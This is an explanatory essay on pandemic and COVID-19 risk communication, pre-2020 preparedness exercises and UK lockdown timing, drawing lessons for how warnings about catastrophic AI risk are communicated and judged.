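# Lessons from pandemic and COVID-19 risk communication for AI

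## What risk communication is, and why the AI debate looks to COVID-19

Risk communication means telling people about a danger, and what they or others can do about it, so that they can judge and act. Health agencies do it during epidemics, and forecasters do it before hurricanes. COVID-19 made it unusually hard because officials had to advise billions of people about a new virus, and some of what they said made people trust them less. People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe have a similar job, and some of them point to the pandemic when they make their case.

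The World Health Organization (WHO) defines risk communication as a "real-time exchange" in which experts or officials and the people under threat share information, advice and opinions. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quote this definition in *Supporting Individual Risk Assessment during COVID-19* (2022) and distinguish risk communication from health promotion. A health promoter tries to bring about a particular behaviour, openly through persuasion and incentives or covertly by arranging people's choices. A risk communicator supplies the facts, with their uncertainties, and leaves the decision to the listener. The two activities can support each other, but the National Academies warn that risk communication suffers if listeners come to think officials are spinning the facts to steer them.

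### Two working doctrines

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, trains officials in a method called Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication. CDC's *CERC* (2018), the introduction to the training manual, sets out six principles. Officials should be first, because people often keep preferring the source that reached them first. They should be right, which includes saying what is still unknown and what they are doing to find out. They should be credible, which means staying honest in a crisis. They should express empathy by acknowledging in words what people are suffering. They should promote action, because having something useful to do calms anxiety and restores some sense of control. Finally, they should show respect, especially when people feel vulnerable.

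The first two principles, being first and being right, conflict because the quickest statement early in an outbreak is seldom the most accurate. CDC's explanation of accuracy resolves this by letting officials say early on what nobody knows yet. The purpose of emergency communication creates a second tension. CDC describes ordinary risk communication as an expert helping people decide, with little time pressure. In an emergency, the aim widens to "explain, persuade, and empower decision-making". Persuasion brings the work closer to what the National Academies call health promotion, which makes the principle of honesty especially important. CDC also lists paternalistic attitudes as one of five pitfalls, along with mixed messages from multiple experts, late information, unanswered rumours and public power struggles.

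The other doctrine comes from Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, and Jody Lanard, a physician who wrote the first draft of WHO's guidelines on outbreak communication. It starts from a formula that Sandman (2024) explained to public health students in *Risk=Hazard+Outrage*. Risk professionals multiply how bad an event would be by how likely it is and call the product risk. Sandman renamed that product "hazard" and added "outrage", his word for everything about a situation that makes people angry, frightened, miserable or otherwise upset. The plus sign is not literal. He puts the correlation between hazard and outrage at about 0.2, so that one accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. He puts the correlation between outrage and how endangered people *believe* they are at about 0.7, which accounts for roughly half the variation, and he thinks this is mostly because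 being upset makes people feel endangered, rather than the reverse. These are round numbers from a lecture, more useful as a rule of thumb than as measurements.

For Sandman, the communicator's task is to bring outrage into line with hazard. When people are in danger but unconcerned, the communicator tries to upset them more, which Sandman calls precaution advocacy. When they are upset about something minor, the communicator tries to calm them down. The CDC has adopted the same aim. This is difficult because people disagree about the hazard, as Sandman concedes. A company may reassure its neighbours about a factory's emissions while an activist group alarms them about the same emissions, both in good faith. Nobody can say how worried the public ought to be until someone settles how large the danger is, and that is often in dispute with a new virus or a new technology.

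*Effective COVID-19 Crisis Communication* (Sandman and Lanard, 2020) gave officials six pieces of advice for a crisis already under way. The first was to avoid over-reassuring people, which it called the most common mistake. Frightened people sense that an official is leaving something out, become more frightened, and trust the official less. Sometimes the reassurance works, which is worse, because people then drop precautions they need. The second was to "proclaim" uncertainty rather than merely acknowledge it, because reporters cut the qualifications, headline writers cut more, and the audience forgets what is left. People are also less angry when the advice changes if the official has loudly said "we are not sure". The other four were to validate people's emotions, to give them things to do (ideally a choice between a minimum, a recommended and a stricter precaution), to admit and apologise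 for errors, and to share dilemmas, especially those that depend on values and that no expert can resolve. Apologising for errors was also one of six core recommendations Lanard made when she drafted the WHO guidelines in 2005, but WHO adopted only the other five because its member states would not accept it.

CDC's doctrine and that of Sandman and Lanard overlap heavily, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Sandman was a consultant on CDC's manual. The first two items in CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* are to avoid over-reassuring and to acknowledge uncertainty. A later item is to stop trying to allay panic, which is rarer than officials imagine. The main disagreement is over how to handle differences among experts. CDC treats conflicting advice as a source of panic. Sandman and Lanard want officials to say when respectable colleagues disagree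 with them, and to explain why. They admit that this is a minority view in a field whose usual advice is to "speak with one voice".

Sandman and Lanard grant that not all of their principles are backed by hard evidence, and that crisis communicators, like public health experts, often rely on intuition and experience. Sandman also told the students that for decades health agencies had answered his pleas for candour by saying that a little dishonesty saved lives and had never backfired. He accepts that they were right until COVID-19. The case for candour therefore rests mostly on its long-term effects.

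### Why rare disasters are hard to communicate

How large a risk seems to people depends only partly on its actual size. The National Academies name three other factors: how well scientists and the people exposed understand the risk, how controllable it looks, and how much dread it evokes. Most listeners have no experience to check a warning against if the disaster has not happened within memory. Numbers do not automatically help. "This action doubles the risk" may mean an increase from one in a million to two in a million, or from one in ten to one in five, and a listener who guesses the wrong baseline will be badly misled.

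There is nonetheless a simple rule for deciding whether a precaution against a rare disaster is worth its price. It builds on the risk professional's product of probability and magnitude. A precaution that costs *C* is worth taking when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the disaster over the period that the spending covers, *L* is the loss if it happens, and *s* is the share of that loss that the precaution would avert.

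Suppose, using invented figures, that a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any given year and would cost $4 trillion, and that a programme of surveillance and stockpiles would avert 30% of the loss. The expected loss is $80 billion a year, so the programme is worth buying at any price up to 30% of that, or $24 billion a year. This ceiling is proportional to each input, so it would be $6 billion if the probability were 0.5% and $60 billion if it were 5%. The calculation also counts a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same as any other dollar, though most people would think it should count for more.

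If the government pays, it spends up to $240 billion over ten years, and there is about an 82% chance that no pandemic arrives in that time. If none does, critics can ask what the money was for.

Sandman (2020), in *COVID-19 Risk Communication Q&A*, credits the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky with a respectable argument against preparing for particular disasters at all. There are many unlikely risks, and anyone who prepares for a few will usually pick the wrong ones. Wildavsky preferred general resilience, meaning capacity that helps in many kinds of emergency. In terms of the rule, such capacity may avert a smaller share of any single loss, but its benefits add up across all the disasters it helps with. Wildavsky also accepted that specific preparation becomes a better investment as a risk starts to look less remote. Sandman thinks the Wuhan outbreak in January 2020 was such a moment,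 and that most companies failed to act on it.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning followed by no disaster, and a miss is a disaster that nobody acted on in time. Anyone who warns about rare events will produce many false alarms, and the example shows how many are acceptable. If the programme costs the full $24 billion, a false alarm wastes $24 billion. A miss forfeits the 30% of $4 trillion that the programme would have saved, which is $1.2 trillion, or fifty times as much. The government therefore breaks even if one alarm in fifty is real. On these numbers, forty-nine false alarms for every true one would look scandalous but would not be evidence of bad judgement.

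That calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who raise them. The severe bird flu pandemic that experts feared in the mid-2000s did not come, and the swine flu pandemic of 2009–2010 was mild. Sandman suspects that health officials in early 2020 remembered both episodes, feared being called alarmist again, and "held their fire". If he is right, the earlier alarms contributed to the failure to warn about COVID-19 early.

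One outcome barely tests a probability, so what happened cannot settle which forecaster was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at 2% and another puts it at 0.2%. A year without a pandemic was 98% likely according to the first and 99.8% likely according to the second, so it should shift anyone's relative confidence in them by less than 2%. Even twenty such years would favour the second forecaster only by a factor of about 1.4. A pandemic would be stronger evidence, favouring the first forecaster by ten to one. But it would do little to separate that forecaster from a third who said 5%, and it could not show that 2% was the correct figure.

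### COVID-19 from first report to the end of the emergency

The dates below for the first months come from WHO (2020), and those for national measures, vaccines and variants come from the CDC museum's timeline. The last date comes from a press conference by WHO (2023).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health authorities in Wuhan, China, report a cluster of pneumonia cases. |
| 23 January 2020 | China locks down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. |
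| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international public health emergency, its highest level of alarm. It counts 7,818 confirmed cases, 82 of them outside China. |
| 11 March 2020 | WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic. |
| Mid-March 2020 | US states begin to close schools, restaurants and bars. |
| 11 December 2020 | US regulators authorise their first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. |
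| 14 December 2020 | The United Kingdom announces a more contagious variant, later called Alpha. |
| June 2021 | The Delta variant becomes dominant in the United States. |
| January 2022 | The Omicron variant reaches about 99% of US cases. |
| 5 May 2023 | WHO ends the emergency, while stressing that the virus is still killing people. |

Governments reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19. The full toll is larger, and statisticians estimate it by counting excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. These include deaths from unreported infections and deaths that occurred because the pandemic disrupted medical care. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, with a peak of 10.4 million in 2021. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) separately estimated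 the toll for 2020 and 2021 alone, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million.

### Catastrophic AI risk and the pandemic comparison

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Those who warn of it include leading academic researchers and the heads of companies that build the most capable systems. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the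 purpose was to open up discussion and make it widely known that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The signatories gave no probability and named no precaution, so the cost rule cannot be applied to their statement. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, made a comparison with COVID-19 that people in the AI debate still use. He said that pandemics "were not on the public's radar" before COVID-19, and that AI risks should not catch the world off guard in the same way. That may be true of the public, but experts had been warning governments about a severe pandemic for years.

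## Pandemic warnings before 2020 and why little was done

Between 2016 and 2019, officials in London and Washington, including ministers and White House staff, rehearsed a severe pandemic, and international bodies published warnings of one. Many of the weaknesses found in the rehearsals were still there when COVID-19 arrived. There are at least five explanations, and the facts support some much better than others.

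### What governments were told

In October 2016, more than 950 people from British government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. The main finding of Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in July 2017, was that the country's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Participants discussed mass burials and which patients the health service would treat, but they had no real evidence about how the public would react.

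*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) traced what happened next. It set out the first findings of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which Hallett, a former judge, chairs. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, and other members of a National Security Council committee discussed pandemic flu and ordered more work, but nobody at the meeting mentioned Cygnus's main conclusion. The committee never met again. The board it set up to do the work held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from the exercise was still incomplete.

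The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, was larger. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran it from January to August 2019. In the final four days, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council took part. In the scenario, tourists carry a new flu virus home from China, and the first US cases appear in Chicago. Participants worked from a forecast that 110 million Americans would fall ill, 7.7 million would be hospitalized and 586,000 would die.

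HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) mostly described problems with authority, funding and supplies. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no means of assigning tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion in new funding immediately, and any delay would let other countries buy the available supplies first. American manufacturers could not make enough vaccines, needles or masks, and worldwide production would not meet demand either. States closed schools at different times, which confused the participants.

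The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) posted its own warning online in July 2019. Scientific American's *FEMA Report Warned of Pandemic Vulnerability Months before COVID-19* quotes the warning's nine-sentence scenario, in which a new flu virus infects 30% of Americans, hospitals are "quickly overwhelmed", businesses close and social distancing is widespread.

The broadest warning came on 18 September 2019, in the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *A World at Risk*. The World Bank and WHO had convened the Board as an independent monitor in 2018, following the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It told world leaders that there was "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pathogen that would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The Independent quoted this passage in *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would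 kill millions*, along with the Board's summary that "the world is not prepared." About fifteen weeks later, Wuhan reported its cluster of pneumonia cases.

Another assessment, the Global Health Security Index, appeared in between, and many people took the wrong message from it. The index scored 195 countries out of 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Its announcement was titled *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019), and the average score was 40.2. But the index also ranked the countries, and CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* gives the top two scores as 83.5 for the United States and 77.9 for the United Kingdom. In February 2020 the World Economic Forum covered the index under the title *These are the countries best prepared for health emergencies* (2020), although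 the article said that no nation was fully prepared.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the index's makers, later tried to correct the impression on its *Risky Business* blog, noting that the United States ranked 175th of 195 on access to healthcare and scored zero on public confidence in government. The index was also based only on public information, so a country could earn credit for a capacity that its leaders then failed to use. Hallett's criticism goes further. She writes that Britain was prepared only to carry out its 2011 flu strategy, which ministers abandoned almost as soon as COVID-19 arrived.

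### The alarms of 1976 and 2009

Officials who heard these warnings could also recall two earlier alarms. In early 1976 a flu virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. In March President Gerald Ford announced a programme to vaccinate every American. Clinics began vaccinating people in October and reached more than 40 million in about ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond the base. In December the government suspended the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Investigators later estimated the extra risk at roughly one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

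The next health secretary, Joseph Califano, commissioned a study of the decision from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) criticized the experts for being overconfident in theories built on thin evidence, and officials for committing themselves to more than they needed to. It did not fault the scientists for taking the virus seriously. Manufacturers had to start making vaccine in the spring, but the government could have stockpiled it and waited to see whether the virus spread before deciding whether to vaccinate people. Instead, officials made both decisions together and did not settle in advance what evidence would make them reconsider.

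The 2009 swine flu was a mild pandemic. That July, British officials published a worst-case planning figure of 65,000 deaths. The official British toll was 457, according to Hallett's table of past outbreaks. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union, accused WHO and national governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also criticised WHO for not being open about its advisers' links with drug companies. In 2011 a review committee convened by WHO and chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of malfeasance, though it did criticise WHO's handling of possible conflicts of interest. The committee also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, but this warning attracted much less attention than the accusations had.

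### Testing the explanations

The Board's explanation was a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which leaders step up their efforts during a serious threat and forget about them once it subsides. The Board had reviewed the recommendations made after the 2009 pandemic and the Ebola epidemic and found that governments had carried out many of them poorly or not at all, according to Healthcare Purchasing News's *Report highlights threat of a respiratory pathogen* (2019).

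Governments kept writing plans throughout the supposed years of neglect, but they neglected the capacity to carry them out. Think Global Health, a publication of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists new international health rules after the SARS outbreak of 2003, an American preparedness law in 2006 after the bird flu scare, and national health security strategies in 2009, 2015 and 2019. Hallett found the same in Britain, where officials created "processes to solve problems" but left the problems unsolved. Between 2009 and January 2020, the British government committed only £3.8 million to "hibernated" studies, which are research projects designed in advance and kept ready for an outbreak.

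Pandemic planning also lapsed after Cygnus because the government moved staff from it in 2018 and 2019 to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Brexit had a deadline, while no one knew when the next pandemic would come. Two ministers told Hallett that the Yellowhammer work later helped, since the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could redeploy against COVID-19. She accepts that it had some benefits, but thinks the pandemic work would have missed its deadline anyway.

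A second explanation is that the findings never reached senior enough officials. On 19 March 2020 President Trump said that nobody knew there would be a pandemic of this size. That same day the *New York Times* disclosed a draft of the findings from the Crimson Contagion exercise. David Sanger, one of the reporters, told NPR that the draft was marked as not for distribution. He could not establish whether it had reached the president. The White House replied that the exercise had been about flu, a different disease.

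Most of the evidence counts against this explanation, at least for officials below the president. The National Security Council had taken part in Crimson Contagion. FEMA's report was online, and Timothy Manning, a former FEMA deputy administrator, said that every relevant federal agency would have cleared it. The Chicago Department of Public Health (2019) presented the exercise to the city's Board of Health that September, with a list of "Top 10 Successes". In Britain, the health secretary had chaired one of the simulated crisis meetings in Cygnus. His successor, Matt Hancock, learned about the exercise and the board following it up, and told the inquiry that he found this reassuring.

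Secrecy did more harm outside central government. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus findings only after another organisation went to court in 2020. In a submission to the health secretary that May, *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, Dodds (2020) wrote that the department had so far refused requests from the public, Parliament and lawyers to release them. Officials published them that October with the UK government's *UK pandemic preparedness* (2020). Hallett thinks wider publication might have brought pressure to act. That is plausible, since people who run care homes and councils had strong reasons to ask what had been done about the 22 lessons.

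Manning offered a third explanation, telling reporters that FEMA's findings did not show negligence and that there had not been enough time to work them into the budget. This is a fair defence for anything written in 2019. A request based on the July report would normally have gone into the federal budget for the year starting in October 2020, and HHS dated its final report on Crimson Contagion January 2020.

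Lack of time does not explain the failure to act on the older warnings. Witnesses told Congress in the summer of 2018 that the United States was unprepared, and the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) describes decades of warnings about gaps in planning. Britain had more than three years between the Cygnus exercise and COVID-19, and the follow-up work was originally due by early 2018.

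Hallett puts most weight on a fourth explanation, that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The government's 2019 risk assessment gave a worst case of 820,000 deaths for pandemic flu and only 200 for any other new infectious disease. Officials based the smaller figure on SARS, which infected about 8,000 people worldwide. Their expert advisory committee had cautioned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond a SARS-like outbreak. Successive risk assessments also referred to a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, did not receive it, and doubts that it ever existed.

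Planners focused on flu and assumed that they could not stop a flu pandemic from spreading. They therefore prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead, but did not build a system for mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine. South Korea had built such a system after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. British officials rehearsed a MERS outbreak in February 2016 and agreed to write a paper on South Korea's methods and to compare quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned these tasks, and nobody completed either one.

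Preparing for the wrong disease therefore explains why Britain had to build its testing system from scratch, but not the other failures. The participants in Cygnus had found the country unready even for flu, which it had planned for. The American scenarios were also about flu, but they described the same shortages of masks and hospital staff that COVID-19 caused. The Board had warned of a respiratory pathogen in general, so governments could have followed its advice without guessing which virus would come.

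The last explanation, that fatigue after false alarms made officials stop believing in the danger, does not fit what they did after the mild pandemic of 2009. British risk assessments named pandemic flu as the most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. In the United States, Congress renewed the preparedness law in 2013.

The mild 2009 pandemic seems to have done harm by making the plans look good. The official British review of 2010 called the response "proportionate and effective", but also warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett concludes that the episode lulled governments, to some extent, into a false sense of security. Seven years after the pandemic, some participants in Cygnus were relying on memories of 2009 instead of written plans. Fatigue may still have affected what officials were willing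 to say in public, as Sandman suspects it did in early 2020, but risk rankings and statutes cannot show whether he is right.

No single explanation covers both countries. The evidence best supports a narrower version of the Board's explanation: governments kept the risk at the top of their lists and continued to write about it, but repeatedly gave the money and staff to something more urgent. The focus on flu then widened the gaps in Britain's preparations.

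### Remembering the warnings that came true

People went looking for these warnings after the disaster had happened. For example, FEMA narrowed 59 threats and hazards down to nine catastrophic scenarios in its report, including major hurricanes, earthquakes and "space weather" that cuts off power nationwide. Reporters returned to the report in 2020 for its nine sentences on a pandemic. If a solar storm had brought down the grid instead, they would have returned for the passage on space weather, and the pandemic scenario would look like another threat that never materialized.

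The timing of *A World at Risk* was also luck, since the Board did not say when a pandemic would come. British officials told Hancock in 2018 that a flu pandemic had a 3% chance of starting in any given year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. At that rate, the chance of one in a given decade is about 26%, so in most decades no flu pandemic would have come and the same warning would have looked exaggerated. The death tolls in the warnings were not especially accurate either. COVID-19 killed far fewer people worldwide than the 50 to 80 million in the Board's warning, but roughly twice as many Americans as in the Crimson Contagion scenario.

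However, some of the warnings officials heard described existing weaknesses, such as too few masks or confusion over who was in charge. The findings of Cygnus and Crimson Contagion were of this kind, and they would have been just as true if no pandemic had come for another thirty years. Forecasts that a pandemic was coming are harder to judge in hindsight, because we remember the ones that came true.

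The spending can also be checked against the odds officials themselves accepted. Hallett cites an estimate that the British government spent more than £376 billion because of COVID-19. A 3% yearly chance of such a bill is an expected cost of about £11 billion a year. If hibernated research could have reduced that by just 1%, it would have been worth about £110 million a year under the cost rule. The government was committing an average of £380,000 a year. Nobody had the £376 billion figure in 2019, but a bill one-tenth as large would still have justified about thirty times the actual spending.

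Not every precaution would necessarily have been justified. Two of the inquiry's expert witnesses said it would be unreasonable to expect Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agrees. She also notes that the disruption from a false alarm can be out of proportion to the burden of a real outbreak. In the 1976 programme, officials believed a warning and went too far in acting on it, so Neustadt and Fineberg's advice to make only the decisions that cannot wait remains useful whether or not the disaster arrives.

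The Board named no year, so a decade without a pandemic would not have refuted its warning. A warning about AI that names a date can be proved wrong. Suppose one expert announces a high risk that humans will lose control of AI within three years, while another expects AI to take several decades to match skilled professionals. If AI reaches that level within five years, the second forecast will have been far too late. If three years pass without a loss of control, many people will see the first warning as a false alarm, like the swine flu warning of 1976. How fair that would be depends on what the expert meant by "high", because someone who put the risk at 30% would have thought a loss of control within three years less likely than not. Naming a date gives governments a reason to act before it passes, as the Brexit deadline did, but the people who named it may find it harder to get attention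 afterwards.

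## January to March 2020: reassurance while infections doubled

On 20 January 2020, Chinese officials confirmed that the new virus was spreading from person to person. Britain locked down nine weeks later, on 23 March. For much of that time, leaders in Britain and the United States told the public that the risk was low or that they had the virus under control. Some of these statements were true when they were made, but they soon became outdated because infections were doubling every few days.

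| Date | What the public heard | What experts or officials knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | WHO tweets that Chinese investigators have found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". | Thailand had confirmed a case the day before, in a traveller from Wuhan. |
| 22 January | President Trump tells CNBC: "We have it totally under control." | Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that about 1,700 people in Wuhan were ill by 12 January. China had confirmed 41 cases. |
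| 1 February | The US surgeon general tweets that risk is "low" for coronavirus but "high" for flu. A *Washington Post* headline calls flu "a much bigger threat than coronavirus, for now". | WHO had declared an international emergency two days earlier. Doctors in Wuhan had described their first 41 hospital patients, six of whom died. |
| 26 February | Trump says the risk to Americans "remains very low". | CDC reports the first US case with no known link to travel. |
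| 3 March | Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, praises the country's "fantastic testing systems" and says he shook hands with everybody at a hospital treating coronavirus patients. | The government's behavioural advisers recommend telling people not to shake hands. Italy has reported 79 deaths. |

The word "low" was a large part of the problem. On 1 February, an American's chance of meeting an infected person that day was tiny. But people who ask about a risk usually want to know whether to prepare, and that depended on where the epidemic was heading. The comparison with flu also ignored the epidemic's direction. Flu kills tens of thousands of Americans in a bad winter, and the coronavirus had no known American victims yet, but its death toll was starting to rise steeply. The *Post* did include the words "for now", but Sandman and Lanard expect readers to forget such qualifications.

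Officials also gave reassurance in private. In January Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, emailed Scotland's chief medical officer to warn her how serious the outbreak could become, while stressing the uncertainty. He had first consulted two other specialists, Jeremy Farrar and Neil Ferguson, who agreed with him. He recalls receiving a polite reply that everything was under control, in an account that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published with its evidence.

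Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, point out that Chinese clinicians began publishing studies of their patients in late January. Combined with figures from an outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship, these gave reasonably solid estimates of the risk at different ages by the spring. By 22 March, less than three weeks after the prime minister's remark about shaking hands, the British government's behavioural advisers had moved away from reassurance and wanted to increase "the perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people. Wood and colleagues object that this meant distorting the risk, which was very small for the young.

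### What a week's delay costs

If infections double every 3.5 days, they grow over *t* days by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.5)

Infections that double every three and a half days grow fourfold in one week, 16-fold in two weeks and 256-fold in four. At that rate, four weeks before reaching 100,000 infections, a country would have had fewer than 400, and almost nobody would have noticed them.

COVID-19 deaths are a late signal because they typically come about three weeks after infection. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) dates England's first death to 5 March and estimates that the virus was then killing about 1% of the people it infected. One death therefore suggests roughly 100 infections by mid-February. At six doublings in three weeks, there would have been about 6,400 infections by the day of that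 death.

England's epidemic grew at nearly this speed. Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found that confirmed cases rose by about 21% a day before any measures took effect, which means they doubled every 3.6 days and grew 3.8-fold in a week. But the 16 March minutes of the government's main scientific advisory committee, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), suggested a doubling time of five to six days. At that rate, a week's delay would multiply infections by about two and a half, so waiting looked much less dangerous than it was.

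### The inquiry's findings on timing

Hallett published her second report, on the decisions of the UK's four governments, in November 2025. In her accompanying statement, *Module 2 Report*, she called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". The governments knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in the reasonable worst case, yet they did not act with any urgency.

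This was partly because they believed the country was ready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) lists "misleading assurances" from the health department among the causes. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, repeatedly told the Cabinet that Britain was well prepared, according to the BBC. The follow-up to Exercise Cygnus had reassured him.

Hallett writes that by 23 March ministers had no choice but to impose a lockdown, and that this was their own fault. They had introduced advisory measures on 16 March, including social distancing and quarantine for households with symptoms. If these had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Since they did not, she concludes, ministers should have locked down a week earlier. The inquiry estimated that the week's delay led to about 23,000 more deaths in England by 1 July, or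 48% of the deaths in the first wave. Hallett also criticises the governments for having no plan for leaving lockdown and for giving too little thought to the harm it would do.

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, rejects the report as a rewriting of history and says experts "advised us to do almost nothing". The inquiry's findings partly support him. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised holding back restrictions until nearer the peak.

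### Behavioural fatigue

One argument for delaying restrictions was that people would tire of them, an idea that became known as "behavioural fatigue". At a press conference on 9 March, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said that "if we go too early, people will understandably get fatigued". On this view, the government should save restrictions for when they would do the most good.

It is still unclear where the idea of behavioural fatigue came from. By 16 March, 681 British behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. The government provided none, according to Harvey (2020), in *Behavioral Fatigue*. Harvey then looked for evidence, both direct and from other fields, and judged it too weak to constrain policy. Sibony (2020), in *The UK COVID-19 Response*, accepts that the fear was intuitively plausible but adds that behavioural scientists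 had not documented such fatigue. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as the British government's "nudge unit", later called decisions based on the idea "at odds with behavioural science".

Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, attributes part of the confusion to how the government was organised. SAGE had a behavioural subgroup, the Cabinet Office and Downing Street had their own behavioural and communications teams, and nobody was clearly accountable for the advice on fatigue. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that this does not explain why so many senior people believed the advice, which seems a fair criticism.

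If people do tire of restrictions, that is a reason to start a lockdown early rather than delay while infections are doubling, because a lockdown that starts with fewer infections can end sooner. Arnold and colleagues estimated that introducing all the measures a week earlier would have cut the time needed in full lockdown from 69 days to 35.

### How solid is the figure of 23,000?

The figure comes from Knock and colleagues, a team at Imperial College London that included Ferguson. They fitted a model of the epidemic to data on deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies, then reran it with different lockdown dates. In the model, locking down a week earlier reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a range of 15,900 to 38,400, so it could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Locking down a week later increased first-wave deaths to 132,800.

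In February 2026 Britain's statistics regulator wrote to the inquiry about its executive summary. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that saying modelling had "established" the reduction made an estimate sound like a fact. The summary had also misdescribed the scenario. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the model started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report used more careful language. He said the original paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures also started earlier, and that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence, not only the model.

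The mistake about the scenario matters more than the choice of verb. By a rough estimate from the growth rates that Arnold and colleagues measured, introducing both sets of measures a week earlier would have removed a week of 21% daily growth and cut the epidemic's peak to about a quarter of its actual size. Moving only the lockdown would have removed a week of the slower growth that followed the voluntary measures, about 6% a day, and lowered the peak by about a third. That would still have saved many lives, but probably a good deal fewer than the model estimated for moving both.

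Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that Heneghan and Jefferson argue the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. This is wrong, since Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine*. The economist David Paton, writing in UnHerd (2025), raises two stronger objections. He cites a cross-country study in which countries that locked down earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. Such comparisons are hard to interpret, because governments facing worse outbreaks have more reason to act quickly. He also cites work by the statistician Simon Wood suggesting that infections in England were already falling before the lockdown began.

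The data used by Arnold and colleagues suggest otherwise, because confirmed cases kept growing slowly until early April, when the effect of the lockdown would have begun to show. But testing was mostly confined to hospitals and health workers, so this evidence is not conclusive. If Wood is right, the compulsory lockdown achieved less than Hallett believes. Voluntary measures and people's own caution would then presumably have stopped the growth, and they too would have saved lives if they had come a week earlier. Arnold and colleagues, using a simpler method than the Imperial team, estimated 34,000 fewer deaths if all the measures had come a week sooner.

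These estimates cover only the first wave. Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions had also come earlier. The inquiry does not suggest that the UK would have had fewer than 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic.

### Waiting for agreement

By 12 March the attempt to contain the virus in Britain had failed. Whitty nevertheless "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", according to the report as quoted by the BBC, and thought it best to wait until WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett considers this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread.

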